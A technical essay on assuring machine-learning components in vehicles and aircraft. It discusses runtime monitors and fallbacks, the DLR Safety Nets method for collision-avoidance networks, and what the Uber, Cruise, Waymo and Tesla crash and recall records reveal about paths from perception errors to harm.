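*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) states that a car at motorway speed may be unable to reach a safe state immediately, and that a highly automated car cannot rely on a human driver to take over. A car that travels at 30 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. While it brakes, the system must keep it in its lane and away from other vehicles. If the main perception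 system has failed, the fallback function needs its own perception to do this.

Aslam and colleagues compare the objects that a camera system and a lidar system find in the area the car is about to enter. They tried this monitor on a model car in a laboratory but did not measure its coverage. A disagreement shows that one system is wrong but not which one, so the fallback cannot simply rely on the other.

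### Whether a monitor should lower the network's assurance level

Cima and colleagues accept that the taxiing design can be a valid solution, but they reject run-time assurance as a general way to lower a network's assurance level. Their first objection is that the fallback may be the hardest part to design. Braking to a stop is simple but not always safe on a motorway or a runway. Airlines and air traffic controllers may also not accept an aircraft that stops without good reason.

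Their second objection is that the monitor would have to do the network's own task, because it must find another aircraft before it can recognise that the aircraft is on a collision course. Such a monitor would be as complex as the network and at least as hard to certify. Designers could probably build a more reliable system by putting the same effort into the main function.

Cima and colleagues also warn that the monitor, the switch and the fallback can interact in unexpected ways and leave the system less safe than before. They cite the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as failures of this kind of architecture. Even a perfect monitor can only detect the network's failures, not help it find more aircraft. They therefore assign a high assurance level to the network, the tracking software and the check for unusual images together, and do not let an outside monitor reduce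 that level. They leave open whether later research might justify some credit for such a monitor.

Their hazard table for the traffic detector indicates how much a perfect monitor, one that turns every undetected wrong output into a detected one, could achieve. With a pilot on board and a threat nearby, the rating falls from hazardous to minor, and the highest acceptable probability rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the aircraft flies itself, the rating falls only from catastrophic to hazardous, and the limit rises from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷. A perfect monitor would not change the rating or the limit for the system that steers an aircraft after touchdown, because even an announced loss of that system is catastrophic.

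Supporters of monitoring can reply that a monitor does not have to repeat the network's task. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that the monitor check a few properties from the system's safety case, which can be far simpler than the software's full requirements. For example, a monitor with good position data can detect that an aircraft is 6 metres off the centreline without interpreting a camera image. This argument holds if some instrument can measure the danger directly and a safe action is available in time, but not if the danger is visible only in the images that the network interprets.

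| Task of the ML component | Simple check of the danger | Safe fallback | Credit for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering along a taxiway | Satellite and inertial position | Slow down or stop | Justified |
| Flying near the ground | Height, position and a terrain map | Climb | Justified |
| Finding pedestrians | Lidar, for some errors | Braking, if there is time | Partial |
| Finding other aircraft by camera | None, unless they transmit their position | The pilot's lookout, if there is a pilot | Not justified |
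| Steering after touchdown by camera | Satellite position, if accurate enough | None in the published design | Not justified |

Whether stopping is safe can change during one journey. Stopping is safe on a quiet taxiway but may not be where the taxiway crosses an active runway.

The measured coverage for pedestrian detection is too low to support a large reduction. A monitor that catches 90% of errors makes the system at most ten times safer. In aviation, the highest acceptable failure probabilities for functions at levels A and C differ by a factor of 10,000. To make up that difference by itself, a monitor could miss at most one dangerous error in 10,000, and its fallback would have to be at least as reliable.

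### Safety Nets

For one aviation task, engineers can find every error in advance because they already have a complete list of right answers. ACAS X, the planned successor to airliners' current collision-avoidance system, advises pilots to climb, descend or turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in tables. The tables are too big for current aircraft computers. Even a heavily thinned-out horizontal table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

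A neural network can store the same advice in much less space, but not without errors, and wrong advice could send the aircraft towards the other one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), combine the network with a list of its mistakes:

1. They train the network on every entry in the table. There is no separate test set, because the network's job is to memorise the table and not to deal with new cases.
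2. They run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the correct advice.
3. They store each entry that the network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, the system consults the lookup table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

They tested this on HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance:

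| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Situations in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections in the lookup table, approximately | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

By construction, the system gives the right advice in every listed situation, however bad the network is, because a worse network only needs a longer list of corrections. The correction takes well under a millisecond. Christensen and colleagues argue that this exhaustive check can meet several of EASA's proposed requirements that statistical tests cannot.

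The memory saving is less convincing. Both systems issue only the best advice for each situation, which fits in one byte. A plain list of this advice would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets take. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more efficient storage would reduce the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB.

Compression would matter more for the real ACAS X. The simplified horizontal system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, but the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion situations per network, instead of 53,792. They do not know how many of these a network would get wrong, so they present their results as a demonstration of the method rather than an estimate of the final size.

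The method needs a complete specification, which means a finite list of all inputs with the correct output for each. No such list exists for camera images, and there are too many possible images to go through. Even the small network that Paul and colleagues assessed for steering after touchdown, which takes images of 8 by 16 pixels in 256 shades of grey, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs. A Safety Net also cannot correct the table it starts from, so the system will give the wrong answer if the table contains bad advice. It will also give the wrong answer if a sensor reports the wrong distance.

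Even for collision avoidance, the guarantee covers only the points of a grid. Real aircraft are almost always between these points, so the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, or one every 9 degrees if they are evenly spaced. Rounding can then shift the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees, which is nearly 800 feet sideways at a distance of 10,000 feet. This can change the advice only where neighbouring grid points have different advice, such as near the boundary between "turn left" and "turn right".

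The original tables handle the gaps between grid points differently, by interpolating the scores they store for each possible piece of advice. The Safety Net can therefore match the tables at every grid point and still give different advice from the original system in between.

An earlier version from 2021 did cover the gaps. Its developers divided the range of situations into boxes and used formal verification tools to try to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table throughout each box. Where they could not prove this, the system used the table. They needed 304,000 boxes for a single pair of aircraft speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee beyond the grid to future work.

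## Accident investigations and recalls

Analysts use worksheets, fault trees and simulations to predict what an error might do to a system. They can then use records of crashes and recalls, which start from events on real roads, to check whether the analysis included the path from error to harm and whether the safeguards along that path worked as claimed.

Accident and recall records vary in quality. An independent agency with access to a car's data can reconstruct a crash to within tenths of a second, whereas a recall filing is a few pages that a manufacturer writes about its own product.

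### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The road had street lights but no crosswalk at that point.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the vehicle's software predicted where an object would go. The software combined the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. It treated an object of unknown class as standing still. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still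 use her speed to predict that she would cross if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software restarted its prediction without the earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
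| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Along the next lane or standing still | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
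| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

The system tracked the woman until the crash and reported no sensor failures, so a worksheet row for "pedestrian not detected" would not describe this accident. The local error was that the system kept changing her classification and never classified her as a pedestrian. The next-higher effect was that the software had no history from which to predict her path, and the end effect was a fatal collision. Piazzoni and colleagues later found a similar weakness in simulation, where a planner that kept losing a pedestrian's history did not brake.

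The error also lasted too long for the car to stop in time. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system therefore had 3.5 seconds after first detecting the pedestrian to predict her path correctly, but every prediction in that time was wrong.

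### The braking delay and the missing safeguards

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. It then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. The operator got no alert when this delay began. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. If the car could still avoid the collision after one second, it braked up to the limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

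A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the limit on sudden braking mattered more than the lost second. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and increased the force at the permitted rate, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start would have reduced the speed to about 18 mph.

An analyst looking at the whole test programme could have listed several other safeguards:

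| Safeguard | Its state on the night |
|---|---|
| Volvo's factory emergency braking | Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving |
| Operator | Looked down from 6 seconds to 1 second before impact |
| Second operator | Uber had dropped this role about five months earlier |
| Camera facing the operator | Supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings |

Uber had switched off the factory braking system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With factory braking active, the car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. It hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

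Volvo chose the 20 variations and assumed ideal sensors, so the 17 out of 20 can't be read as an 85% probability. The system's stated speed range for pedestrians also ended at 43 mph, about the car's speed. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, reproduced the crash on a test track with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Together, these results make it likely that the factory system would at least have reduced the harm.

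The operator was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She might have looked up in time from the shorter glances, but a worksheet based on one missed hazard in 100 would have been far too optimistic for this trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

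The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also cited research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. A safety analysis that relies on a human supervisor to catch errors therefore has to reassess how reliably the supervisor will catch them as developers improve the software.

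After the crash, Uber changed nearly everything that had contributed to it. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and could brake hard to soften an impact. Uber also gradually removed the one-second delay, put a second operator back in the car, and moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to pedestrians in other unusual situations.

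### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In the Cruise crash, the fallback manoeuvre of pulling over caused much of the harm. On 2 October 2023, a car in the next lane hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then moved again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

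Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Fortune (2024) reports that, as a result, the software classified the accident as a side-impact collision and started to pull over.

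Pulling over is sensible after an ordinary side impact with another car, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again, but it is one of the worst things a car can do when a person is underneath it. In worksheet terms, the local error was the wrong location, the next-higher effect was the wrong choice of fallback, and the end effect was the dragging. The missing safeguard was a check that nobody was under the car before it moved.

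In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software running on 950 vehicles. A closing document from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, quotes the description of the defect. After some collisions, the collision detection subsystem could make the car try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of it.

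The crash shows why a single failure probability for a fallback can mislead. Most collisions involve other vehicles, so an engineer who estimated the probability from all collisions might find that pulling over rarely makes the harm worse, but the probability is close to 1 when a pedestrian is lying under the car. The fallback also relied on the same faulty information about the woman's location, so it did not protect independently against the first error.

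Most public knowledge of the technical causes comes from a report that Cruise paid for. Koopman (2024), who used the report to analyse the crash, describes it as a 109-page legal review and a partly redacted 86-page technical analysis. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the review, had both Cruise and GM as clients, and that the report leaves out GM's internal discussions. These limitations matter more for establishing who knew what than for establishing the sequence of events, which includes errors that reflect badly on Cruise.

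According to Fortune, Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after the impact, but not that it had then dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission. An analyst working from those early accounts would have recorded a collision followed by a safe stop, and might have counted the crash as evidence that the fallback worked.

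### Waymo's recalls

Companies usually handle a recall of driving software without bringing the cars to a workshop. They update the software or restrict where the cars may drive, then describe the defect to NHTSA. In its 2026 filings, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. Every copy of the same software has the same weakness, whereas a badly made brake part might affect only a few per cent of recalled vehicles. The number of vehicles recalled therefore reflects the size of the fleet and is a poor measure of how often the error occurs.

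Waymo's first two recalls, in 2024, followed collisions with a towed pickup truck and a utility pole. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles at increased risk of hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo filed the report in May 2025 but had begun replacing the affected software in November 2024, so a recall can be dated months after the fix begins.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus but moved off before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), an entry in a recall database, lists 3,067 vehicles and a software update as the remedy. The cars had detected that they should stop, so the error was in deciding when to go, and a test that counted only missed buses would not have found it. The error would be severe if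 children were getting off the bus.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty taxi that detected water it might not be able to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, and slowed down but did not stop. The perception component worked correctly, but slowing down was not enough on a fast road, where a flooded lane can make a car lose control.

The third kind of defect took Waymo several attempts. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Either the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In November 2026 Waymo issued a further recall for closed lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts the events behind it. The three recalls from 2026 compare as follows:

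| Recall | Vehicles | Events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded lanes, May | 3,791 | 1 | No driving at times and places with a higher flood risk, final remedy in development |
| Closed freeway lanes, July | 3,871 | 13 | Software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows down |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | 11 | No final remedy yet, cars stay off freeways |

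The entries in April and May led to the July recall, and those in November came after Waymo had installed its remedy:

1. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.
2. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software in June, and started to resume freeway service on 25 June.
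3. In November, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, because the entries had recurred despite the earlier corrections, as KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports.

A remedy in a recall filing is a claim about a safeguard, like an entry in a worksheet, and later events can show that the remedy was inadequate. In the same month, Waymo also recalled the cars because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

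The 13 entries behind the July recall happened on only three days, with five on one day and seven on another. A systematic error would be expected to produce this kind of clustering. The clustering also means that the 13 entries provide less information than 13 independent ones would.

How severe an entry is depends on the context. The DMV based its order on the workers, vehicles and equipment in these zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo told Newsweek nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near Burlingame. The July filing mentions no collisions either. But even if all 13 entries were harmless and independent, the probability that harm follows the error (β) could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, or 63% if each of the three days counts as one event.

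### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras alone, as Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. Sun glare, fog and dust can obscure the cameras' view of the road ahead. Tesla therefore added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the view is too poor and warn the driver.

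NHTSA began investigating this monitor in October 2024. By March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In some, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

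The error leads to harm in only a few steps. FSD fails to detect the vehicle ahead, the monitor fails to detect the poor visibility, and the driver has no time to brake. Poor visibility is a common cause of all three failures, because the fog that obscures the cameras' view also makes it harder for the driver to see that something is wrong.

Tesla began work on an updated monitor the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. With so few cases, the long-run share could be anywhere from 7% to 70%, and "made a difference" does not necessarily mean the car would have avoided the crash.

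In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of an investigation. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles. The defect is still only alleged, and Tesla has not filed a recall in this case, so no recall filing describes a remedy.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, asks for the figures an engineer would need to assess the monitor. They include how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, how long it takes for the driver to get an alert, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. These resemble the detection and reaction times in ISO 26262. NHTSA also wants all material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. Judging by its title, the document may bear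 on how much protection a second kind of sensor would have given.

### Harmless errors and prevented accidents

Investigations and recalls can prove that a path from a machine-learning error to harm exists, which no worksheet can do. One crash is enough to refute a claim that an operator always takes over or that pulling over is always safe. But these records are little help in estimating how often such failures happen, because they mostly begin when something has gone wrong.

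To estimate β, an analyst needs to know how many errors led to harm and how many did not. In an invented example, one kind of error happens a million times and causes 10 crashes, while another happens 20 times and causes 4. The first has a β of 0.00001 and the second has a β of 0.2, but accident records alone would make the first look more important. The crash counts are still useful, since the first error does more total harm, but an engineer who expects the second to become more common needs to know its β.

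The Uber investigation found that the company's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators reported that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Nobody published how often the software had changed its classification of such a pedestrian in cases where no one was hurt, for example because the pedestrian was far enough away or the operator braked. One death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a death rate anywhere from one in 9,000 trips to one in 2 million, and even this range is doubtful, since the route was chosen for analysis because of the crash.

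Accidents that a safeguard prevents are even harder to count. If Volvo's braking had been on and had stopped the car in time, there would be no crash report, and the changing classifications might have been recorded only in a software log. The simulation of 20 variations estimated what the missing safeguard would have done. Developers could also study safeguards that work by logging every time a monitor or operator intervenes and simulating what would have happened otherwise.

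A system can also be recalled despite a good overall safety record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its safety chief said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. That is the company's own comparison, and an average over all driving can easily hide a dangerous response to one situation, such as encountering a school bus.

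NHTSA needs mileage data to calculate a crash rate from the nine Tesla crashes, and its letter requests monthly figures for each driving mode. The agency would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in fog or glare. The count of nine crashes may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for similar crashes.

Some public records contain little beyond the end effect. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. In the public reports, Tesla blacked out why the cars had stopped. A car may have reacted to an object that was not there, or the driver or a hardware fault may have stopped it. Each cause would belong in a different row of the worksheet.

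Other crashes may involve no perception error. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. If the parked car hid the child until the last moment, even a perfect detector might not have prevented the collision. In that case, the useful question would be how fast the taxi should drive past a school when children are arriving.
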